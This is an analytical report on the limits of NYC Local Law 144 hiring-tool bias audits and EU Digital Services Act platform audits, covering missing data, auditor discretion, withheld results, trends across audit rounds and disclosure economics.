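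Test data can be worse, since the city sets no standards for it. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Every group then has the same chance of beating the median, so the impact ratios will come out near 1.0 unless the groups are small, whether or not the hiring tool is biased. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The rule allows test data only where there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but Cen and Alur observe that the rule never defines the phrase, so the auditor also has considerable discretion over when to use test data.

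### Missing race and sex data

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the applicants the tool had assessed, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Applicants usually don't have to give this information, and sometimes the vendor holds the scores while the employer holds the demographic records. The city bars auditors from filling the gaps with inferred or imputed demographics, which avoids one source of error but leaves everyone of unknown race or sex out of the ratios.

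Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each result. For a given group, let *n* be the number of known applicants, *s* the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

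The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. The researchers divide both limits by the selection rate of the most favoured group, which they hold fixed, to get the limits for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5, and another 50 applicants' group is unknown. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1.0. If all 50 unknown applicants belong to the first group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 0.33 (50/150), if none of them were selected, to 0.67 (100/150), if all of them were. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33.

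Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case under this method. The method assigns all of those applicants to the group the researchers are examining and assumes the tool rejected them. The researchers repeat this for each group, but the worst cases cannot all be true together because the same applicants cannot all be Black and also all be Asian.

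Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones. If the group in the example made up a fifth of the known applicants, it would get 10 of the 50 unknown ones, and the range would narrow to between 0.91 and 1.09. Under this assumption, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They doubt that the mix is the same, based on earlier research into how employers collect demographic data. Both percentages show that many of the reassuring ratios depend on applicants the auditor could not classify. They are not estimates of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule, and both include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

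There is also reason to expect missing demographic data to make a tool look fairer than it is. The BNH.AI auditors reported in their IAPP article that many employers are more likely to have demographic data for candidates who reached an interview than for those they turned down. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 38 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. The employer knows the race of everyone who advanced but of only half the people it rejected. The auditor then sees 50 successes among 75 white applicants and 38 among 69 Black applicants. Those rates are 67% and 55%, so the ratio rises to 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold, even though nobody hid anything and rejected applicants of both races disclosed their race equally often.

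Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown. This would partly remedy the problem without requiring auditors to ask anyone for more information. In the earlier example, if the tool had selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants, the worst case would be that the 25 it rejected all belonged to the group and the 25 it selected did not. The possible range would shrink from 0.67–1.33 to 0.8–1.2.

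### People and questions the audit leaves out

The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity. An employer can have a complete audit and learn nothing about how its tool treats older, disabled or pregnant applicants, although hiring discrimination against all three groups is a long-standing concern. Auditors may go further than the law requires, but nearly all the auditors whose work Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required categories. Extending the list would be hard with this method. Many applicants would be reluctant to disclose a disability, for example, which would probably make the missing-data problem worse.

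Even within race and ethnicity, auditors may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, compare this threshold with census figures for New York. Native American and Alaska Native residents make up about 0.2% of the city's population, and Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders about 0.04%. People of two or more races make up about 3.4%, but they fall below the threshold when split by sex, at 1.8% for women and 1.6% for men. In an applicant pool that resembled the city, an auditor could leave all of these people out of the combined table's ratios. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work at the audit firm Eticas, want the exemption removed. Publishing the ratios with a warning about sample size would be better than omitting them because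 they change sharply with each decision.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selects people who can do the job. An employer that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.0 for every large group. A tool can also get a ratio of 1.0 while judging one group much more accurately than another. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups would do the job well, and the tool advances 50 people from each group. If 45 of those advanced from the first group are capable but only 25 from the second, the impact ratio is still 1.0, although the tool has rejected 5 capable people in one group and 25 in the other. To detect this, an auditor would need to know how well applicants would perform, including those the employer never hired. Job performance matters in American discrimination law because an employer may be able to defend a low ratio by showing that the test serves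 a business need, but the audit provides no evidence on whether it does.

A hiring tool is usually one stage among several. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that in their own audits, technical choices before the model runs and human decisions after it can significantly change who gets hired. Managers might correct a biased ranking or make it worse, and Bommasani and colleagues cite studies that support each possibility. Local Law 144 does not specify how much of this process the auditor should examine. Its rule defines a selection rate partly by who moves forward in hiring, which may depend on a recruiter as well as the software. Cen and Alur found it unclear whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision.

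An audit of one tool at one employer also cannot detect what happens to a person who faces similar software at every job they apply for. In the pymetrics data, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions received no recommendation for any of them, which is more than chance would produce. The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so some of these people may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs. Either way, an auditor comparing group averages would not identify them.

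### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Supporters of the law can reasonably reply that a simple number is better than an ideal audit that nobody carries out. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who would have been good at the job. Despite their criticisms, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say this makes the city's choice understandable, and they regard the law as an important step towards standard audits. They also say their software performs the audit for a fraction of the cost of manual work. They sell that software, but the claim is plausible because the calculation is mostly division.

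New York's audits provide no impact ratio for human recruiters, so they cannot show whether a tool with a ratio of 0.75 is replacing people with a worse one. One member of the public argued in a comment on DCWP's page for the rule that the usual alternative, a person glancing at a CV for ten seconds, cannot be audited. That overstates the problem, because an employer can calculate impact ratios for its recruiters from the same kind of records, even if nobody knows why a recruiter rejected a particular CV.

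The claim that the audits are comparable is weaker. Under the rule, the impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, because the auditor had divided by something other than the highest rate. This can change a reader's conclusions. If the rates are 60% for a very small group, 50% for a large one and 42% for a third, the third group's ratio is 0.70 measured against the highest rate but 0.84 measured against the large group's rate. Most of these audits were DCI's work on HireVue tools, so the 54% reflects one firm's method more than general confusion, but readers comparing HireVue's customers with other employers would still be comparing different quantities.

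Auditors also make choices that the rule leaves open. When a tool sorts people into top, middle and bottom tiers, one auditor may count only the top tier as selected and another the top two. Someone who applied for 30 jobs at the same company may count 30 times or once. The data may cover one year or three, and some of the 2024 audits seem to cover the same period as the 2023 audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected from the population breakdowns in published audits that the applicants were not from New York. Some tables contained selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants beside them.

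Whether such an audit is better than none depends on its data and presentation. Just over half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so the calculation can reveal disparities that outsiders would otherwise not have seen. An audit that covers nearly all of an employer's own recent applicants gives a job seeker or a regulator meaningful results to ask about. An audit of random scores is worse than none if it leads people to trust the tool. One company published a dashboard, based entirely on test data, in which every result was green. One auditor said tools had "passed" its criteria when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

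Most of these faults are in the audit's inputs, and the city could correct several of them without making the audit much more expensive. It could require ratios for each position at the employer's actual cut-off and enforce its own definition of the denominator. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would also restrict the data to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to New York, and would have regulators re-examine a small share of audited systems in depth to deter companies from supplying misleading data. The drawback is that data from one position in one year may include only a handful of people from some groups. Bommasani and colleagues had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. A bank with thousands of applicants could meet the stricter standard, but a firm that hires ten people a year would still need pooled data, and its applicants would need to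 know that the ratios mostly describe other companies' candidates.

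## What do the EU's platform audits examine, and what do they miss?

An audit under the Digital Services Act mostly examines whether a platform has the procedures, settings and records that the law requires. Auditors have caught late replies to complaints, gaps in advertising data and errors in published reports. They have rarely tested what a recommender system shows people over time. For the law's broadest duty, to reduce systemic risks, they have mostly checked the process the company used to assess itself.

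### How an audit proceeds

The auditor reviews the previous year. EY's second audits of Google's services covered June 2024 to May 2025, and EY finished them on 27 August 2025, according to Google's response. Platforms published that round of reports around the end of November, so readers learned about systems as they were six to eighteen months earlier.

Most auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for giving assurance on matters other than past financial statements. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied all 19 first-round reports and found that only the auditors of X and Wikipedia had not relied on it. The standard provides five main ways to gather evidence, which Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace back to financial auditing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether users can turn off recommendations based on profiling,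 as Article 38 requires. The auditor could use:

- inspection: read the policy, the system settings or a sample of the code;
- observation: watch an employee switch the option on and off;
- inquiry: ask the responsible managers how the option works;
- confirmation: get corroboration from a third party, such as a contractor that tested the option;
- re-performance: carry out the platform's own check again, independently, and see whether it gives the same result.

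Auditors also choose between testing controls and testing outcomes. A control is a procedure meant to keep the company compliant, such as a rule that nobody may change the ranking code without a legal review. In a control-based test, the auditor checks whether the procedure exists and works. In a substantive test, the auditor checks outcomes, for example by sampling deleted posts and checking whether each user received an explanation.

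Zornetta found that substantive tests clearly predominated in the first round of DSA audits, although critics often accuse the auditors of checking only controls. Auditors may have favoured substantive tests because the platforms' controls were too immature to rely on. In the second round, KPMG found that no service's controls over its recommender system were good enough for an auditor to rely on alone.

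Sampling past cases works well for auditing a duty about individual decisions, such as explaining a deletion. It works less well for a recommender system, whose effects depend on what it shows different people over weeks of use. A payroll control that works in March will probably still work in June unless someone changes it. A recommender keeps learning from new data, so its behavior can change even if nobody touches the setting the auditor inspected.

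### A setting can exist and not work

EY checked that Facebook users could find and change their recommender options at any time. But campaign groups had complained that the choice to turn off profiling was "non-sticky", meaning that it did not last. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a legal critique of the first round, EY's report did not mention this problem. An auditor could have found it by turning off profiling, closing the app and opening it again the next day.

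FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, made a similar mistake. It reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires. Zornetta points out that the European Commission had reached the opposite preliminary conclusion. FTI was otherwise the most critical of the first-round auditors, so even an auditor willing to criticise its client can reach the wrong conclusion if its test is weak.

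A platform's own account of its algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who compared the explanation feature with TikTok's documentation might have found nothing wrong.

EY stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits. Holznagel calls this a white flag. EY also wrote that it had examined the algorithms as far as the specific duties required, which supports a milder reading, and no auditor could guarantee how a constantly changing system will perform. But several of those duties concern the algorithm's effects, so an auditor can't assess them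 fully without forming a view on how it operates.

The Commission's delegated regulation gives auditors some justification for not running tests. They must analyse compliance "including as regards algorithmic systems", but they have to run tests only where they still have reasonable doubts. Holznagel argues that this is a minimum, and that years of published research, journalism and leaks should have given any auditor of a large social network such doubts.

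### Different tests of the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors handled three duties in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. Two researchers read each report in full, about 180 pages in all, and the team recorded the evidence and methods the auditors described.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
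|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender selects content | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the audit period |
| Show no profiling-based ads to users who are minors "with reasonable certainty" | Reported validating how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
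| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that assign responsibility for the data | Tested a filter that blocks ads containing banned keywords |

Meta had stopped showing any ads to users it identified as under 18. But if a 13-year-old claims to be 20, Meta can show that child targeted ads and still meet the standard EY used. YouTube's auditors did address the harder problem of working out who is a minor, but outsiders can't tell how well YouTube does it.

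None of the three methods for sensitive data would detect proxies. An advertiser that can't select "people with diabetes" might instead select people interested in glucose monitors and reach much the same audience.

KPMG gave TikTok worse conclusions where it admitted lacking evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims that the published report did not support with figures. Solarova and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' behaviour. If so, a platform is better off with an auditor who asks fewer questions. Four reports are too few to establish that methods explain the results. EY may have put supporting figures in confidential annexes, and KPMG may have had a less forthcoming client. But EY used different methods for YouTube and Facebook, so methods varied within a firm as well as between firms.

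Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how eight audits checked a narrow duty in Article 26(2). Platforms must let users label their posts as commercial, as an influencer should when a company pays for a recommendation. The only procedure that all eight auditors used was to ask the platform's own staff how labelling worked. Five inspected the code behind the label, and two checked whether the label appeared in other EU languages. Only Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn gave a sample size, which was one video.

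All eight platforms passed, including X, which had no labelling tool and expected users to type a hashtag such as #ad. EY's description of Pinterest's labels did not match Pinterest's own policy. But EY also noticed that people uploading videos through YouTube's mobile app could not use the label available on the website, and YouTube agreed to add it there.

### Simulating users

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to supplement these methods with what they call algorithmic auditing. The auditor creates artificial users, has them use the platform as people would, and records what the algorithm shows them.

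To test whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, the researchers would create one set of accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and another with stated ages of 18 to 25. Both sets would have the same mix of interests, such as gaming, beauty and fitness, and the same spread of genders and EU countries. Each account would first search for and watch videos on its topic. It would then use the platform for up to an hour a day for, say, 20 days, while software counted the ads that matched the account's interests. If the minors did not see significantly fewer matching ads than the adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

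The method is promising, but this test is too lenient. The law bans all profiling-based ads to known minors, while the test only checks that minors see fewer of them than adults do. If 60% of the adults' ads matched their interests and 30% of the minors' did, the platform would pass, even if only 10% would match by chance. The test could also wrongly fail a platform that obeys the law, because with too few accounts it might find no significant difference between minors and adults. Comparing minors with each other would be better. If 15-year-olds with a history of watching gaming videos see more gaming ads than 15-year-olds with a history of fitness videos, while both groups are watching the same thing, the platform is probably using their histories.

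Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that auditors would need separate software for each platform, that the artificial users behave less naturally than real ones, and that a recent study found such audits hard to replicate. The method also can't show whether a company handles complaints properly or has a competent compliance department, so it would have to complement the existing audits. Its great advantage is that outsiders can use it without the platform's help. An official auditor, who has a legal right to all relevant data, could go further and check which ads the platform delivered to real minors.

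### Platforms set many of the benchmarks

Many DSA duties use words such as "timely" and "frequently" without giving a number. For example, a platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Facebook told EY that it defines "frequently" as at least seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. A user could therefore post six such items a year without triggering the rule. Facebook defined "timely" complaint handling as within 72 hours.

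Holznagel found no case in which EY had told Meta that its interpretation of the law was inadequate. EY's contract with Meta provided that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Where Meta did not define a term, EY copied the text of the law as its criterion.

The delegated regulation encourages this by having auditors start from the company's benchmarks. Auditors also reasonably worry about inventing law, since they are not judges and two firms might interpret "timely" differently. Before the first round, the technology lobby CCIA Europe (2023) suggested limiting early audits to duties with a yes-or-no answer until regulators and courts had clarified the others. The audit firm Forvis Mazars proposed that the first audits give only limited assurance, a lower level of confidence, until auditors and platforms had agreed on the criteria.

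Holznagel thinks auditors have to interpret the law anyway, because otherwise they are only checking whether the platform complies with its own interpretation. Some disagreement between auditors would be useful, since it would show regulators where the law is unclear. FTI interpreted the law in roughly this way when it audited X. To decide whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, it ran readability tests and stated the standard it had used, so readers could disagree with that standard.

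Publishing the platforms' benchmarks has some value even when the auditor accepts them. Before the audits, few outsiders could have known how many infringements Facebook tolerated.

### Risk assessment and the paperwork around it

Articles 34 and 35 require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. An auditor could check whether the company followed a sensible process, or whether it found the right risks and did enough about them. The delegated regulation requires both, since auditors must analyse whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". But most of its detailed provisions concern the process, and most of the first-round audits also focused on process.

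Platforms must, for example, do an extra risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search had recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. In those recommendations, the auditors didn't identify any feature that the company should have assessed but hadn't. To do that, they would have had to decide what counts as critical.

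FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI faulted X for treating the policy only as a way of reducing risk, without also considering whether leaving the posts up created risk. This objection was about the substance of X's assessment, while most of FTI's other objections were about missing steps and documents.

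The second round of audits was similar. According to KPMG, auditors repeatedly asked for better documentation, especially of how companies assess new products. On the duty to reduce risks, auditors' conclusions were fully positive in 30% of cases, positive with comments in 43%, and negative in 9%, while auditors reached no conclusion in 17%. On the duty to keep the supporting documents, conclusions were fully positive in 87% of cases.

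### Withholding opinions during investigations

Many of the missing conclusions followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it. In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on the safety of minors, manipulative design and systemic risk, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's.

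The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. EY wrote that it therefore could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion on Facebook's compliance. Albert suspects auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if they approve something the Commission later finds unlawful.

Holznagel objects that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance, with no exception for duties under investigation. The most obvious legal excuses do not work either. Confidentiality allows a company to remove sensitive passages from the public report, but the auditor must still do the work. A lack of cooperation might justify a gap, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. A company might invoke the right not to incriminate itself, but Holznagel argues that companies have this right only in limited form, that it would only prevent the material from being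 used to impose penalties, and that the auditors had not raised it.

EY could have given a conclusion on the evidence it had and added that the Commission was still investigating. The auditors' best reply is that the delegated regulation allows a disclaimer when the evidence is insufficient. FTI also used that option, stating in the audit report published by X (2024) that it had omitted obligations for which it lacked evidence. But evidence that a platform fails to produce is different from evidence that someone else might have. "Reasonable assurance" does not mean certainty, and a journalist or a former employee might always know something the auditor doesn't.

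An investigation should, if anything, lead auditors to test more. Under the delegated regulation, auditors must run tests when outside information gives them reasonable doubts, and Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as such information.

The Commission may lose little from a disclaimer, because it can still investigate the platform with stronger powers than any auditor. The public loses more, because an investigation can take years and the audit offers no conclusion in the meantime. The Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December 2025, when Albert criticised it, and does not seem to have done so since. It has invited comments on the law as a whole (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, set priorities for 2027 at a meeting in November.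 Its summary of the meeting covers minors, consumer protection, illegal content and trust in information, but does not mention audits.

### Are the results improving?

KPMG, which sells these audits, compared the conclusions in the first two rounds:

| Conclusion on each obligation | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
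| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed, from 84% in the first round to 83% (19 of 23) in the second, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative.

The percentages in the table weight every obligation equally, so having a contact point for the authorities, which every service managed in the second round, counts as much as protecting elections. The percentages also leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, which can make results look better. For example, if auditors reach 100 conclusions and 11 are negative, the negative share is 11%. If nothing changes at the platforms the next year, but the auditors withhold five of the negative conclusions because the Commission has opened investigations, six of the remaining 95 are negative and the share falls to 6%. X's results changed partly in this way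 after it replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld conclusions where the Commission was investigating, but one service can't account for the whole shift.

Four services were also new in the second round. One of them, Stripchat, had a fully positive audit, which alone would raise the average by about one percentage point.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Negative conclusions fell from 26% to 5% on the duty to give users a statement of reasons when removing their posts, and they also fell on several duties to publish data. A company can fix such problems with a better template or a more complete database, and an auditor can easily check the fix. Greater leniency among auditors is unlikely to explain the improvement alone, because negative conclusions rose on other duties. They rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they have reported, and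 from none to 23% on the duty to prioritise reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers".

The recommender results are harder to believe. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on recommender duties were negative, depending on the obligation, and in the second round none were. Yet KPMG found that many platforms still explained too little about how their systems weight different factors. Auditors who now rate this "positive with comments" may be recognizing progress, or they may have lowered their standards.

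Wikipedia's results show how unstable the scores are. It was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round and had the highest share in the second, although it kept the same auditor, Holistic AI. Part of the change may come from how KPMG counted the conclusions. Holistic AI gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, so a single criticism could count several times.

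Auditors also treated open investigations inconsistently. In the second round, KPMG found no negative conclusions on X's individual obligations, but BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. Determining whether compliance improved or the testing changed would require following the original 19 services, repeating the same tests each year and counting missing conclusions separately.

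### The third round

When Scott and Jahangir reviewed the 2026 reports on 1 December, some had not yet appeared, so there are no comparable totals. The clearest change is that most companies now compare their measures for protecting minors with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. In them, the Commission rejects self-declared age as a sufficient check and calls for age verification for high-risk content. This gives auditors a standard that the platforms did not write.

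FTI, which audits Pornhub, again found it non-compliant on protecting minors. Pornhub still refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. The guidelines don't fully explain the verdict, since FTI had reached the same one the year before, but they make such a judgement easier to defend.

The third round also adds the EU's code of conduct on disinformation to the audits, as Compact reported. The code contains 44 commitments and 128 measures. Auditors can check many of these from documents, but they will need to test the recommender systems to find out whether users see less disinformation.

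## Are unfavourable audits kept from the public?

Some New York employers have paid for a bias audit and then not posted it, but nobody knows how many, or how many of those audits were unfavourable. The first published audits looked suspiciously good, but a larger collection contains plenty of bad results. In the EU, platforms routinely publish audits that find breaches of the law, although the reports come out late and companies may black out parts of them.

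### Why an employer might stay silent

If an audit shows an impact ratio of 0.7 for Black applicants and the employer posts it, any rejected Black applicant can take the figure to a lawyer. The auditor will have calculated it in much the same way as an investigator looking for disparate impact. An employer that doesn't post the audit breaks Local Law 144 but has faced little risk of a fine. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

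An employer that cares only about money would compare the expected cost of withholding an unfavourable audit with that of publishing it. If withholding it carries a 1% chance of a $500,000 fine, the expected cost is $5,000. If publishing it adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a $5 million class action, the expected cost is $50,000. These figures are invented, but *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may give employers advice based on this kind of comparison.

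The real gap may be smaller. *Null Compliance* cites only one settlement over algorithmic hiring, in which the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023, less than the theoretical maximum fine for a year. That case concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, which is much easier to prove than discrimination inferred from a ratio. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though private plaintiffs can still sue. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the city. Most of the evidence on withholding dates from 2023, and employers probably have less reason to hide a bad audit now than they did then.

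### Audits that employers withheld or removed

The strongest evidence comes from auditors. Between July and December 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). *Null Compliance*, a companion study, reports that several audit firms had clients who withheld an audit of a tool within the law's scope. Auditors are well placed to know this, and although they are not quite neutral, because stricter enforcement would bring them business, several described the same thing. *Null Compliance* does not report how many clients were involved or what their audits showed.

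An employer might also withhold a good audit. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023), an article in the Cybersecurity Law Report, quotes an auditor whose clients set their audits aside after the city's final rules changed the definition of a covered tool. The clients had decided that their staff were involved enough in hiring decisions that the law did not cover their tools. A lawyer in the same article thought some companies had read "publish" as giving the results only to candidates. That reading is hard to defend, since the rule requires a summary on the employer's website, but it would keep good and bad results alike from the public.

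One removed report is more suggestive. An employer posted an audit showing impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups and took it down before the *Null Compliance* searches began in October 2023. Other researchers had saved a copy. The employer did not reply to the team, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. But the rule requires employers to keep the summary up for six months after they last use a tool. If the law covered this tool and the employer used it after enforcement began on 5 July, the report should have been online until at least January 2024.

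Other audits have disappeared without any sign of a motive. *Auditing Work* found 19 early audits, some of which later went offline. Gerchick and colleagues saw that employers and auditors often posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old results. This is usually legal, because the law requires only the most recent audit, and it may just be how the company updates its website. But no one can check whether a tool has improved unless someone saved the earlier version, so the researchers began making permanent copies.

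They also released their data, which would allow a better test of motive. If employers drop bad audits on purpose, the 2023 reports with low ratios should be less likely than the others to be followed by a 2024 report. With only 25 reports from 2023, the test could detect only a large difference.

An employer that can influence an audit's result beforehand may not need to withhold it. In *Auditing Work*, one auditor said that the city's guidance barely covers sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. The auditor denied doing this. Such an audit would count as published and favourable, so a search for missing reports would not reveal the problem.

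### What the published ratios show

*Null Compliance* analysed 386 impact ratios from 13 reports and found only nine, or about 2%, below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet audit workers said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers may be publishing mainly their favourable audits, but acknowledges that it could not prove this.

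Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of 116 audits. The two results count different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | *Null Compliance* | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First months of enforcement | July 2023 to early November 2024 |
| Sample | 13 reports from employers | 44 reports from employers and vendors |
| What they counted | Single impact ratios | Whole audits, each with many ratios |
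| Identical reports | Counted once | Counted for each organisation that posted them |
| Below 0.8 | 9 of 386 ratios | At least one ratio in 53% of 116 audits |

An audit with two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all their combinations can contain 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count it among the 53% of audits with at least one. The nine low ratios in *Null Compliance* could have come from as few as one report or as many as nine, so the share of its reports with at least one could have been anywhere from 8% to 69%. The later figure of 53% falls within that range. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each audit's tables for sex, race and the two combined separately, the share of tables with a low ratio was 23%. None of the low ratios came from the tables for sex alone.

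The larger study therefore weakens the case that unfavourable audits are withheld. If most tools have at least one low ratio and most published audits report one, the published audits do not look unusually favourable. The remaining evidence of withholding is the auditors' testimony that some clients did not post their audits, and the one report that was removed.

Employers may also be more willing to publish a low ratio if they can blame a small sample. Fleischer-Black compared five companies' audits. Three covered thousands or millions of applications, and their lowest ratios were 0.82 (NBC Universal), 0.83 (Bloomberg) and 0.90 (Morgan Stanley). The Hartford, an insurer, published ratios as low as 0.33, but for two jobs with 140 and 136 applications, and its audit included a warning that ratios from such small samples could be meaningless. Frito-Lay published ratios of 0.62 and 0.65 without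 giving the number of applicants. If small samples do make employers more willing to publish, the audits that stay hidden could be the ones with low ratios from large samples, which are the most informative, but five companies are too few to show this.

### How much could withholding distort the picture?

Suppose auditors complete 100 audits, 60 of which contain a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish all of the other 40 but only 6 of the 60. Readers would then see 46 audits, and 40 of them (87%) would have no ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all completed audits.

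The same arithmetic also works backwards from the published 53%. If employers were only a tenth as likely to publish an audit with a low ratio as one without, about 92% of all audits would have to contain a low ratio to produce that figure. This is possible, but it goes well beyond what the auditors said. If employers were half as likely to publish such an audit, about 69% of all audits would contain a low ratio, which fits the auditors' account fairly well. The published results are therefore compatible with moderate withholding, but it is hard to believe that employers withhold as much as in the first example.

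### When does silence mean bad news?

Economists argue that withholding unfavourable information should not work. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

Suppose five employers have audits with lowest impact ratios of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and applicants know that each employer has an audit but not what it shows. If none of them publishes, applicants assume the average, 0.7. The employers with 0.9 and 0.8 are above that, so they publish. The average of the remaining three is 0.6, so the employer with 0.7 publishes too. The average of the last two is 0.55, so the employer with 0.6 publishes. Only the employer with 0.5 is left, and applicants can infer its result from its silence. If this argument is right,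 the city would not need to make publication compulsory.

The argument fails if applicants can't tell who has an audit, as Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are 100 employers and only 50 have audits, ten at each of the five ratios. Applicants assume that an employer without an audit is average, at 0.7. If the employers with 0.6 and 0.5 stay silent, applicants can't distinguish them from the 50 that have nothing to publish. The silent group averages 0.66, which is better than those employers' own results, so they have no reason to publish. If only ten of the 100 employers had audits, the silent group would average 0.69, and an employer hiding a bad result would look almost average.

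New York resembles this last case, because most employers have posted nothing and outsiders can't tell which of them were required to have an audit (null compliance). The argument also holds only if publishing good results has no downside for employers. A ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from a lawsuit, so even employers with good results may prefer to publish nothing. Applicants must also read the audits and respond to them for the argument to hold.

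The DSA avoids the problem Dye described because the list of covered services is public and a report missing after the deadline looks suspicious. Platforms have also published their negative audits, including FTI's critical report on X.

### The example of clinical trials

Medicine has dealt with selective publication for longer. Turner and colleagues, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), compared journal articles with the files of the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive. Researchers and companies had published 37 of those 38, but only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 articles made the result look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. Turner and colleagues could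 measure this difference only because the regulator held the unpublished results.

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally to report the results there within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and for 64% by the time of the study. The FDA can impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

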